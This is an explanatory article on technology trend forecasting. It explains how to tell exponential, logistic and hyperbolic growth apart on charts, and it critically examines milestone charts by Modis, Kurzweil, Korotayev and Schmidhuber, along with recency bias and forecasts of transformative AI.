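# Long-run technology trend charts and AI forecasting: telling acceleration from saturation

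## Growth curves and how they look on a chart

A technology trend chart plots a measure of technical progress, such as the number of transistors on a chip or an AI system's score on a test, against the date. In trend extrapolation, forecasters fit a line or curve to the past values and continue it into the future. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies of this kind and found that growth curves had stayed popular over the preceding decade. It also notes that extrapolation succeeds only if the forecaster chooses a suitable curve.

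Acceleration is hard to tell from saturation by eye. Many technology charts climb steeply at their right edge, and at least three different histories can produce that shape. The percentage growth rate may be rising, which is the useful meaning of "acceleration" on a trend chart. The rate may be constant, in which case growth is exponential but not accelerating in this sense. Or the series may be halfway up an S-curve, which rises fastest in the middle and then levels off. A forecaster needs to know which, because the three curves diverge soon after the data end.

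### Four curves and their growth rates

In this section, y is the quantity, t is time and y′ is the amount y gains per unit of time. The growth rate, y′/y, is that gain as a fraction of the current size, and it distinguishes the four curves that matter here.

- Linear growth, y = a + bt, adds the same amount b every year. Its growth rate, b/y, falls as y gets larger, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.
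- Exponential growth, y = y₀e^(rt), multiplies y by the same factor every year. Its growth rate is the constant r, and its doubling time is the constant ln 2/r (roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate).
- Logistic growth, y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), is the standard S-curve. K is the ceiling and t₀ the inflection point, the date at which y reaches K/2 and rises fastest. Its growth rate is r(1 − y/K), which starts near r, has dropped to r/2 by the inflection point and goes to zero at the ceiling.
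- Hyperbolic growth, y = 1/(a − kt), has the growth rate ky, which rises in proportion to y itself. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and the formula reaches infinity at t = a/k.

*Mathematics of Predicting Growth* (Nielsen, 2015) describes most of the growth curves in this section with one equation, y′/y = p + qy. If q is zero, growth is exponential. If q is negative and p is positive, growth is logistic. If q is positive, y goes to infinity at a fixed date, and the curve is purely hyperbolic when p is zero.

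Growth can also be superexponential, with each doubling quicker than the last, without being hyperbolic. If the growth rate rises steadily with time instead of with size, y eventually exceeds any exponential but stays finite at every date. Nielsen (2018), in *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures*, calls this second-order exponential growth. Shrinking doubling times therefore do not by themselves imply that growth will become infinite at some date. Even when growth is hyperbolic, the infinity on the curve should not be taken literally. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report by Google DeepMind researchers, observe that frictions in finite natural systems typically lower the growth rate long before that date, producing an S-shaped curve.

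Quoting a single doubling time for a whole series assumes that it grew exponentially. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (Nielsen, 2015) criticizes the "rule of 70" for this reason, since the rule holds only for exponential growth. In an example from MathBench, a University of Maryland teaching site, a dollar bought about 140 pixels of digital camera in 1994 and, after adjusting for inflation, about 20,000 in 2005. That is a factor of 143, or 7.2 doublings in 11 years, which works out to one about every 18 months. But the calculation used only two points, and all four curves can pass through any two rising points. The 18 months is an average and doesn't show whether the doubling time was getting shorter or longer.

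Extra data points help less than one might hope in telling growth curves apart. The table below shows three invented series that all equal 100 in year 0 and are growing at 5% a year at that point. The exponential is 100e^(0.05t), the logistic curve has a ceiling of 400, and the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in year 20.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 82 | 81 | 83 |
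| −2 | 90 | 90 | 91 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 110 | 111 |
| 4 | 122 | 121 | 125 |
| 10 | 165 | 157 | 200 |
| 15 | 212 | 190 | 400 |
| 19 | 259 | 217 | 2,000 |
| 40 | 739 | 331 | (no value) |

From year −4 to year 4, the series grow by about half, and the gap between the highest and lowest never exceeds about 3%. Their growth rates differ more clearly. The exponential rate stays at 5%, while the logistic rate falls from 5.3% to 4.6% and the hyperbolic rate rises from 4.2% to 6.3%. This is why it helps to look at the growth rate, y′/y, before looking at y. But noise can obscure these differences, since a 3% error in one of two readings taken two years apart shifts the estimated annual rate by about 1.5 points, as much as the differences themselves. Statistical fitting is needed to determine whether real data can separate the curves.

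The physicist and forecaster Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculated how far a logistic S-curve falls behind the exponential it matches at its start. The exponential is 15% higher than the S-curve when the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, 50% higher at a third of the ceiling, and twice as high at the inflection point. (Modis describes these gaps as fractions of the ceiling, but the numbers are fractions of the S-curve's current value.) He thinks nobody can still confuse the two curves at 13%. That seems too confident, because a forecaster doesn't know the matching exponential in advance and can only fit one to the points so far. The fitted exponential can have a different growth rate that keeps it close to the S-curve for longer.

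### Linear, logarithmic and log-log axes

On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts. Linear growth appears as a straight line, and any exponential growth curve looks flat at first and then nearly vertical.

By Modis's figure, the number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors has doubled every two years since the early 1970s. A quantity growing at that rate doubles 20 times between 1970 and 2010. On a linear chart of those years, the curve reaches an eighth of its final height in 2004, a quarter in 2006 and half in 2008, so the last six years take up 87.5% of the height and 15% of the width. The value for 1990 is about a thousandth of the final one, or a fifth of a millimetre on a chart 20 centimetres tall. A reader would date the takeoff to about 2004. If the chart ended in 1990 instead, the last six years would again take up 87.5% of the height, but the takeoff would appear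 to be in 1984, when the value was too small to see on the first chart.

If a square chart runs from zero to the final value and spans n doublings, the slope of an exponential at the right edge is n × ln 2, whatever the growth rate. Three doublings give an angle of 64 degrees, ten give 82 and twenty give 86. The steepness at the right edge therefore depends on how many doublings the chart's maker chose to include. Over a very short window, the curve looks almost straight. Over a quarter of a doubling time, it departs from a straight line by less than half a per cent.

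The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea that exponential growth has a "knee" beyond which it turns explosive. The blogger amitp (2005), in *Singularity is near*, objected that the apparent knee always sits near the right edge of the chart, so viewers always believe it has just happened. *Why every moment looks like a turning point in exponential growth*, an undated blog post, shows this by cutting one exponential series into 20-year windows. Growth seems to start after 1915 in the 1900–1920 window and after 1935 in the 1920–1940 window. Modis notes that stretching or shrinking a linear vertical axis also moves the knee along the curve.

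In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) partly concedes this. He describes the coming "singularity" as the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth, but adds that there is no mathematical rupture and the rates stay finite. He argues more convincingly that exponential growth can go unnoticed until it reaches a large enough scale. In the 1980s, the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years and hardly anyone noticed. A decade later, it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same time and everyone noticed. The growth rate was the same, but the network had become much larger relative to society. A threshold of that kind can be real, but it has to be identified from facts about society because nothing in the shape of an exponential curve shows where it lies.

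A logarithmic vertical axis gives equal distances to equal ratios, so 1 to 10 takes as much room as 10 to 100. The slope of a curve on this axis is its growth rate. Exponential growth is a straight line, linear growth gradually flattens, and hyperbolic growth bends upwards until it is vertical. A logistic curve flattens from the start and has no visible inflection point, because its growth rate always falls. By the time it is steepest on a linear axis, its slope on the logarithmic axis has halved. A logarithmic chart is therefore better for spotting both early slowing and acceleration.

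One test for hyperbolic growth is to plot the reciprocal of the data, which falls along a straight line, 1/y = a − kt, if the growth is hyperbolic. Nielsen (2016) uses this plot in *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Growth of Human Population* and argues that historians who divide population growth into a slow era and a fast one have mistaken a single hyperbolic curve for two processes. The reciprocal plot compresses the largest values near zero, so it hardly shows a slowdown among them. These are usually the most recent values, which forecasters care about, so a logarithmic chart alongside it helps avoid missing a slowdown.

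On log-log axes, where both scales are logarithmic, a straight line means a power law, y = ct^p, with slope p. A hyperbolic curve is also straight, with slope −1, if the horizontal axis counts the time remaining until the date when the curve reaches infinity. Exponential growth in time since some starting date bends upwards on these axes, so an upward bend doesn't indicate acceleration as it would on a chart with only a logarithmic vertical axis. The chart-maker also has to choose a zero point for time. Kurzweil's chart of historical milestones uses "years before present", so the period from 10,000 to 1,000 years ago gets the same width as the period from 100 to 10 years ago.

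### What the ceiling belongs to

A curve flattens because the measure, a single technology, or capability in general has saturated. People often argue past each other because they have different kinds of saturation in mind.

A test scored from 0 to 100% must saturate, or level off, near the top, however much the systems taking it improve. The nonprofit METR rates AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate. This scale has no upper limit in principle, but the tasks used to measure it only go up to a certain length. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR added tasks in November 2026 that would take people far longer than those in its original set. In METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model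 capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that measuring these capabilities has become more difficult.

The choice of unit can also change a curve's slope partway along. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how a task's difficulty for AI systems relates to the time it takes humans, using 228 tasks and 26 systems. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps are factors of ten and look the same size on a logarithmic axis. A period of fast growth in such a series could reflect only AI systems crossing the range where difficulty hardly rises.

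Kurzweil's account of progress includes saturation. Each "paradigm", such as shrinking transistors, produces exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and then another takes over. In 2001 he expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and the growth of computing to continue. Modis accepts that S-curves follow one another but disputes that the transitions are smooth. In *There will be no singularity extended* (2011) he argues that periods of slow growth separate them, and in the 2012 chapter that a larger S-curve eventually caps the whole sequence. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) prove that in a model that multiplies several S-curves together, the product grows roughly exponentially until the last inflection point has passed, and then flattens. To forecast from the exponential phase, an observer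 would need to know whether another component is coming, which a chart of the product does not show.

People want to forecast general capability, but it has no agreed unit. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (hardware, spending and algorithmic efficiency multiplied together) grows about tenfold a year, but they leave open how much capability this adds. The same compute trend is consistent with linear growth in capability, if each equal step needs a constant multiple of compute, and with exponential growth, if capability is proportional to compute. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes a seven-month doubling of "AI capabilities" and extrapolates to systems about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. This extrapolation warrants caution because a factor of 5,000 can describe a score, but it is unclear what it would mean for capability.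 The paper also notes that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks.

### What a forecast of transformative AI has to decide

Many long-run forecasts try to date the arrival of transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), introduced the commonly used definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*: AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complains that most readers take this to mean something far smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business literature. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black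 Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

Since "comparable" leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a second definition that a system can meet in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or over half of world wages, unaided and at a similar cost to human labour.
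- It could itself be the main driver of such a transition, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

He says that neither definition strictly implies the other. The difference matters for forecast dates, because systems could meet the jobs criterion, which is about what they can do, years before they have the effects on the world that the first definition requires. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous.

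A forecaster has to define the event, choose a measurable series as a proxy for it, decide what level of that series corresponds to the event, and project how the series will grow. Official scenario exercises concentrate on the last step. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts its five scenarios by whether the rate of advance will have slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) has four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

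In the invented series above, the date of the event depends heavily on the type of curve. If the event corresponds to a level of 300, the hyperbolic curve reaches it in year 13, the exponential in year 22 and the logistic in year 33. If the level is 500, the first two dates move to years 16 and 32, and the logistic curve never reaches it.

If growth is exponential, even a large error in the estimated level shifts a forecast date surprisingly little. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark-based estimates of the time horizon overstate what AI systems manage on real work by a factor of 33 at OpenAI, after his own adjustment of the data, and 41 at Google. He also grants that even a 100-fold discrepancy is only about seven doublings. That is a delay of a little over two years if the time horizon doubles every four months, or about four years if it doubles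 every seven. The delay stays that small only while the doubling time holds. If growth follows an S-curve with less than a 100-fold rise left, the same discrepancy means that the forecast event never happens.

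## Assembling a chart of historical milestones

A milestone chart plots selected historical events by date and shows the gap between each event and the next. In the best-known example, "Countdown to Singularity", from Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the gaps shrink from billions of years to a few decades. Kurzweil printed three versions, which differ in their axes or their events. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, could find no source for the events in one version, but another carries a credit to Modis. The data for that version first appeared in Modis (2002), *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. That paper includes every list it used, so a reader can retrace each step: choosing lists, dating the events, merging them, computing the gaps, choosing axes and fitting a curve.

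### From 13 lists to 28 milestones

Modis wanted to measure how complexity has grown since the big bang. His first attempt used 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics objected that the choice might be biased. He then collected 13 lists of major events, with 302 dates in total. They included the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", lists from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, several books on human origins, a list that the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer wrote for him, and one of his own. Only Boyer and Modis had set out to name the 25 most significant milestones in the history of the universe. The other authors had different purposes, and some covered only part of the period. One list contains only human ancestors and relatives that appeared between 4.4 million and 100,000 years ago.

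Dates often differ between the lists. Five of them give dates for the control of fire ranging from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago, and dates for the invention of writing range from 5,000 to 40,000 years ago. For some lists, including Sagan's and Boyer's, Modis assigned the precise years himself. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) dates a milestone to when society began to feel its effects, which for AI he takes to be 2023. Dating milestones by first invention would give a different year.

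To merge the lists, Modis sorted the 302 dates into time bins that get wider further back in time. He chose the bins so that each would contain one cluster of events, and used the peak of each cluster as the date of a merged, or "canonical", milestone. This produced 28 milestones, from the big bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome in 1995. He says the right bins became obvious once he plotted the dates at several scales. Still, the number of milestones depends partly on his choice of bins, and narrower ones could have split some clusters and shortened the gaps between milestones.

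The choice of lists matters most for recent events. Modis included his own list partly because the others neglected the twentieth century. Sagan put modern science, nuclear weapons and space probes into a single entry dated to the present. The only entries in the 13 lists dated between 100 years ago and the present are two from Modis's list. One puts nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor at 50 years ago, and the other puts the Internet and the genome at 5 years ago. The last two points on the chart therefore rest on his judgement alone, while the early part is supported by many sources.

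### From gaps to a fitted curve

Modis needed a number to plot for each milestone. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time that passes before the next one. He then assumed that all 28 milestones are about equally important, on the grounds that each is among the most important events of all time. It follows that

added complexity = importance / gap to the next milestone.

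A milestone followed by a 50-year gap therefore added twice as much complexity as one followed by a 100-year gap. The calculation uses only dates, so "complexity" here measures how often milestones occur. The chart would not show whether the transistor mattered more than the Internet. Longer lists have shorter gaps, which would give them more complexity, so Modis rescaled the 13 lists to give the same total complexity over the same period.

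He used each milestone's number in the sequence, instead of its date, for the horizontal axis. He argued that recent milestones are too close together for any exponential or logistic function of time to describe them all.

The same curve can be exponential when plotted against the number of milestones and hyperbolic when plotted against calendar time. In Modis's exponential fit, each milestone adds 2.13 times as much complexity as the one before, so each gap is 0.47 times as long as the last. The fit gives 13.4 years for the first future gap, then 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on, which adds up to about 25 years for infinitely many milestones. At any milestone, the time left until this end date is about 1.9 times the coming gap, so the frequency of milestones is inversely proportional to the time left, which is hyperbolic growth in calendar time.

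Modis compared the exponential with the growth rate of a logistic curve, which is bell-shaped, so milestones come faster and faster until the inflection point and then slow down. He fitted both curves to 27 values, since the 28th milestone did not yet have a gap after it, and reported confidence levels of 70% for the logistic and 30% for the exponential.

Each of these percentages is the chance of a misfit at least as large as the one he found if that curve were the true one, not the chance that the curve is true. They match the chi-squared values in his results (a measure of misfit relative to the error bars), which are 20.2 for the logistic, with 24 degrees of freedom, and 28.3 for the exponential, with 25. Both curves are acceptable by that test. A direct comparison favours the logistic more strongly, because its one extra parameter lowers chi-squared by 8.1. If the exponential were true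 and the error bars were right, an improvement that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The error bars are the weak point because Modis had no spread of dates to measure for milestones with only one source, such as those of the last 100 years. By his own account, he arbitrarily assigned them the average error. Yet the comparison between the exponential and logistic curves depends on those recent milestones. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024, first published in a journal in 2022), Modis grants that the two curves fit about equally well except at the last point, the gap after the 1950 milestone. His fitted parameters imply a gap of about 29 years for the exponential and 42 for the logistic, and the gap in his list is 45 years. The statistical case for the logistic curve therefore depends largely on his decision that no event between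 1950 and 1995 belonged on the list.

Modis had other reasons to prefer the S-curve. The exponential would put successive milestones five days apart within 25 years, which he considered absurd. He also argues that complexity is low in both very orderly and very disorderly systems. Coffee with cream is easy to describe before anyone stirs it and after it is fully mixed, but hardest halfway through. In his 2012 chapter, he adds that natural processes that look exponential always turn out to be S-curves. These are arguments that growth must slow eventually, but they don't give forecasters the date they need.

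The logistic fit put the next milestone 38 years ahead, and the exponential fit put it 13.4 years ahead. (For later milestones, the "years from now" entries in the 2002 paper's table are actually the gaps between successive milestones. Modis adds them up correctly in the text, giving logistic milestones in 2038, 2083 and 2152.) Because the bell curve is symmetric, future gaps would lengthen much as past ones shortened. Modis concluded that the universe was about halfway through its life, with roughly 15 billion years left. This forecast for the whole universe rests on a curve whose peak depends on a few recent gaps, which is a reason to distrust milestone number as a measure of time.

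### A worked example with 14 milestones

*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) applies the same method to a shorter list that covers only human history. The table below gives Modis's dates in years before 2000, so AI's −23 means 2023. Each gap is the difference between consecutive dates, and the last column is the assigned importance of 1,000 divided by that gap.

| No. | Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to next (years) | Added complexity |
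|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Domestication of fire | 700,000 | 400,000 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | *Homo sapiens*, spoken language | 300,000 | 200,000 | 0.005 |
| 3 | Earliest burials | 100,000 | 60,000 | 0.017 |
| 4 | Earliest rock art | 40,000 | 29,930 | 0.033 |
| 5 | First cities, agriculture | 10,070 | 4,620 | 0.22 |
| 6 | Wheel, writing | 5,450 | 2,914 | 0.34 |
| 7 | Classical thought, democracy | 2,536 | 1,121 | 0.89 |
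| 8 | Zero and decimals | 1,415 | 928 | 1.1 |
| 9 | Renaissance, printing press | 487 | 287 | 3.5 |
| 10 | Industrial revolution | 200 | 103 | 9.7 |
| 11 | Modern physics, electricity, cars | 97 | 46 | 22 |
| 12 | Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 51 | 46 | 22 |
| 13 | Internet, genome sequencing | 5 | 28 | 36 |
| 14 | AI, big data, social media | −23 | unknown | none yet |

The last three gaps are 46, 46 and 28 years. AI has no value yet because the next milestone hasn't arrived, and Modis fits his curve to only the first thirteen milestones. AI's value would be 143, four times the Internet's, if the next milestone arrived in 2030, but 13, about a third of the Internet's, if it arrived in 2100. What AI itself does would affect its value only by bringing the next milestone forward or delaying it. Similarly, the Internet got its value of 36 only when Modis added AI to the list.

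This makes statements about AI's rank hard to interpret. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (Modis, 2023) predicts that AI will add somewhat less complexity than the Internet, while the 2026 paper predicts that it will add more. The 2023 paper puts the next milestone at about 2052, 29 years after AI, and the 2026 paper puts it at about 2050, 27 years after AI. The gap after the Internet was 28 years, so moving a mid-century forecast by two years is enough to reverse the ranking.

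According to the 2025 paper, Modis began assembling the 14 milestones by combining three of his older lists, including his own, with 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences. Four scientists, two of them laureates, looked at his list and suggested one or two additions each. He reads this as tacit approval of the rest, but it is weak evidence because people who start from someone else's list are likely to leave most of it alone. The total came to 128 events, which he again merged into clusters.

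Small changes to such a list can alter the apparent trend. The table below shows the gaps since the industrial revolution for four versions of the list. The first two use Modis's dates, and the last two add a hypothetical milestone to the 2026 list.

| Choice of events and dates | Successive gaps (years) |
|---|---|
| Dates in the 2026 paper | 103, 46, 46, 28 |
| Average date of all events in each cluster, from the 2025 paper | 127, 55, 44, 28 |
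| Microprocessor added at 1971 | 103, 46, 22, 24, 28 |
| Social media as a separate milestone at 2008 | 103, 46, 46, 13, 15 |

None of these choices of milestones is obviously wrong, but they produce different trends. The first row shows a pause and then a shorter gap. In the second row, each gap is shorter than the one before. If the microprocessor is included, milestones came fastest in the middle of the twentieth century and have slowed slightly since. If social media and AI are counted separately, milestones have come about three times as fast since 1995 as before.

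### Scoring the forecasts

Modis (2020), an update to his earlier forecasts with the same title, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reports that none of the milestones predicted by the exponential trend for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. The logistic trend still put the next milestone at about 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In the paper on entropy and complexity, Modis counted five overdue milestones by 2021. He wrote that there had been many small advances but nothing like the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

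The following year, Modis began counting AI as a milestone. In the 2025 paper, he says it came ten years before the date he had forecast, 2033. He nevertheless concludes that AI seems to reinforce his old finding that complexity is at its peak.

By his own count, the gap after the Internet was 28 years. The logistic had predicted 38 years, which was 10 too long, and the exponential 13.4, which was almost 15 too short. But the 2002 paper had counted both forecasts from 2000, giving 2038 and 2013. The updates evidently count from the 1995 milestone, as the definition of a gap requires, which moves each date about five years earlier. By the dates first published, the logistic put the next milestone, AI, 15 years too late, and the exponential put it 10 years too early.

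The number of milestones is stronger evidence against the exponential. Measured from 1995, the exponential predicted infinitely many milestones by about 2020, and Modis recognizes one. If his list is right, he has good grounds to reject the exponential. But the logistic didn't fully pass the test either. At its peak, the 2002 curve predicted one milestone every 38 years, while the curve in the 2025 and 2026 papers predicts one every 27. The peak has also moved from the Internet to just before AI. A forecaster who refits an S-curve after each surprise and again finds the peak near the newest event has little evidence that the peak is real.

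Modis chose the recent events, favoured one of the two curves and then judged whether a new milestone had occurred. In the 2025 paper, he recalls someone telling him he should have included Facebook because it was "just as important as the Internet". He wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook was. Yet social media now appears in his fourteenth milestone, alongside AI. If another judge had made social media a separate milestone and dated it to 2008, they would have scored the exponential's first forecast as exactly right.

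He argues that society recognizes most milestones of this rank immediately, as it did with the Internet and AI. If so, independent judges should agree on them easily. Anyone making such a forecast should decide in advance who will name the next milestone and by what rule. One possible rule is that it must appear in most of a set of lists written by people who haven't seen the forecast.

### Extending Kurzweil's chart

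In *The Singularity*, a 2005 Washington Monthly blog post, Kevin Drum pointed out that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. Drum agreed with Kurzweil that genuine machine intelligence was coming, but asked why the chart implied that it should already be about to arrive.

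Kurzweil replied by email that extending a log-log plot is not valid because a logarithmic time axis cannot run into the future. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and wrote that the chart's only purpose was to show that biological and technological evolution had accelerated. A forecaster may extend a straight line only if time is on a linear axis and the other quantity is on a logarithmic one, as in Kurzweil's charts of computing price-performance, and only after checking that the underlying technologies will not saturate.

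Kurzweil is right that the line can't be used as a forecast, though his reason is incomplete. The horizontal axis counts years before the present, so a straight line with a slope of 1 means that each gap is a fixed fraction of the time between the event and the present. The gaps must then shrink to zero on the date of the chart. A chart of this kind from 1900 would have implied infinitely rapid change in 1900. If inventions are a week apart at one month before the present, they are about three months apart at one year before it. Drum's answer therefore depended on how close to zero he drew the line.

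However, the reply does not address Drum's other point. He had extended the line up to the present, not into the future. If the chart is meant to show that change has accelerated, the 30 years missing from it are part of the evidence.

Korotayev avoided the problem with the axis by letting the data determine the date at which the gaps reach zero. He took Modis's milestones without the big bang, as Kurzweil had, and turned each gap into a rate by dividing one by its length. He then looked for the end date that gave the best fit. The result was

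y = 2.054/(2029 − t),

where y is the number of milestones per year and t is the calendar year. Each gap is about half the time remaining until 2029. The fit has an R² of 0.999, meaning that the curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation, and an exponential in calendar time fits far worse. Korotayev concludes that Kurzweil, who calls the pattern exponential, had drawn a hyperbola without noticing.

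The high R² is weak evidence for the date. It reflects a match over billions of years, and for an event 10,000 years ago it makes almost no difference whether growth becomes infinite in 2029 or 2050. Only the last few gaps can distinguish the two dates. The formula gives gaps of 63 years after 1900, 38 after 1950 and 17 after 1995. Modis has 50, 45 and, if AI counts as the next milestone, 28. His gaps have gone from shorter than the formula implies to much longer. Continued from 1995, the hyperbola would have put milestones at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2027, with infinitely many more before 2029.

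Korotayev does not expect that to happen either. He reads the date as an inflection point after which the pace of change will begin to slow, partly because world population followed a similar hyperbola until the early 1970s and then fell below it. Read this way, his formula points to a slowdown, as Modis's logistic does, even though his curve goes to infinity and Modis's peaks.

The best evidence that the pattern isn't just Modis's invention is a second list of 20 turning points in the history of life and civilization, which the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled from entirely different sources, most of them Russian. Only one event has roughly the same name and date in both lists, yet the same fitting procedure gives an end date of 2027 for Panov's. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, writes that he had serious doubts about how both men selected,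 described and dated their events until he saw how closely the two curves matched. The match makes it unlikely that one person's taste produced the whole pattern. But Modis and Panov presented their lists within about two years of each other, and if people tend to list recent events more densely than distant ones, both lists would give an end date soon after they were compiled.

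## Checking whether the choice of events creates the acceleration

Modis and Panov may share a recency bias, because people know and care more about the recent past and so list more events from it. A simple form of this bias is enough to produce the straight line on Kurzweil's chart, even if history never accelerated.

### How recency bias draws a straight line

Suppose one notable invention appeared every 25 years for 7,000 years, and all were equally important. In 2000, someone compiles a short list that covers the whole period and gives about equal space to each tenfold step back from the present (10 to 100 years ago, 100 to 1,000 and so on). They choose inventions from 25, 50, 100 and 200 years ago and so on, doubling the age each time, which gives just over three per tenfold step. The table below shows this list and the lists the same method would have produced in 1900 and 1500.

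| Age when listed (years) | Gap to next listed event (years) | List of 2000 | List of 1900 | List of 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 3,200 | 4400 BC | 4500 BC | 4900 BC |
| 3,200 | 1,600 | 1200 BC | 1300 BC | 1700 BC |
| 1,600 | 800 | AD 400 | AD 300 | 100 BC |
| 800 | 400 | 1200 | 1100 | 700 |
| 400 | 200 | 1600 | 1500 | 1100 |
| 200 | 100 | 1800 | 1700 | 1300 |
| 100 | 50 | 1900 | 1800 | 1400 |
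| 50 | 25 | 1950 | 1850 | 1450 |
| 25 | none yet | 1975 | 1875 | 1475 |

In all three lists, each gap is half the age of the event that opens it, so plotting gap against age gives a straight line on log-log axes. If the line continued, the gaps would shrink to zero in 2000, 1900 and 1500 respectively, and each list maker would conclude that history was converging on their own lifetime. The lists also differ in how they cover the same centuries, since the list of 1500 has four events from 1300 to 1500, while the list of 2000 has none between 1200 and 1600.

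The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) shows that if events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline, the ratio of neighbouring ages is constant, so the gap between events is proportional to their age. A straight line fitted to Modis's gaps and ages on ordinary axes has an R² of 0.7. This is weak evidence that the choice of events creates the acceleration, because the few events that are billions of years old dominate the fit, and real hyperbolic growth would also produce a straight line.

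Real lists tend to converge a few decades after they were compiled rather than on the date of compilation. Recency bias can produce this too. If list makers leave some minimum space between even the newest events, each gap might be proportional to the event's age plus, say, 29 years. Extrapolated forward, the gaps would reach zero 29 years after the list was made. For a list made in about 2000, this is the same formula as Korotayev's hyperbola, which ends in 2029.

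*A Cute Gimmick* (Technology Liberation Front, 2006) imagines drawing Kurzweil's chart in 1906, with the printing press 450 years in the past, the steam engine 200, the railway 100, the telegraph 70, the telephone 30 and radio 12. It puts the singularity in about 1945. That date is rough (a straight line fitted to the five gaps reaches zero in about 1891), but the gaps shrink towards the list maker's own time.

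The choice of events can also create apparent acceleration outside technology. In *Postscript Re*, his reply to Kurzweil, the computer scientist Lanier (2000) lists 1776, the American Civil War, women's suffrage, civil rights and the movements of the 1960s, and recalls that social progress seemed to be heading for a singularity in about 1969. He also shows that someone could argue that space exploration is winding down by listing Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions of the late 1990s, in that order.

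### Schmidhuber's series and the memory hypothesis

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), proposed an accelerating series of his own and then asked whether human memory had created it. The series covers computing:

- 1623: Wilhelm Schickard's mechanical calculator.
- 1834–1840: Charles Babbage's concept of a program-controlled computer.
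- 1931–1941: the theoretical work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, and Konrad Zuse's first working program-controlled computers.
- 1990: the World Wide Web.

The gaps are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years. Halving the last gap puts the next radical change in 2015, and Schmidhuber expected the remaining changes to converge between 2030 and 2040. He predicted that some computers would match the brain's raw computing power by 2015, but he did not say what the radical change would be. Many advances of the mid-2010s could therefore count as the predicted change.

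The pattern depends on which events he left out. He treats the move from relays to tubes, transistors and chips as "rather predictable, incremental progress". If he had counted the transistor, which Bell Labs researchers built in the late 1940s, the gaps after 1941 would have been about 7 and 42 years instead of one gap of about 50.

Schmidhuber found the same halving in all of human history. He takes 2040 as the end point and counts back in lifetimes of 80 years. He puts the spread of modern humans from Africa at 512 lifetimes before the end, agriculture at 128, the second industrial revolution at two, and personal computers and the web at half a lifetime. He allows each date an error of not much more than 10%. But his entry for eight lifetimes, or about 1400, includes both the Mongol Empire and the Reformation. Each is more than a century from that date, while 10% of eight lifetimes is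 64 years. Entries this broad make it easy to find something that fits each date.

*2006* (Schmidhuber, 2007), a companion paper on the history of AI, uses the longer list to put the next change at about 2020, five years later than the computing series does.

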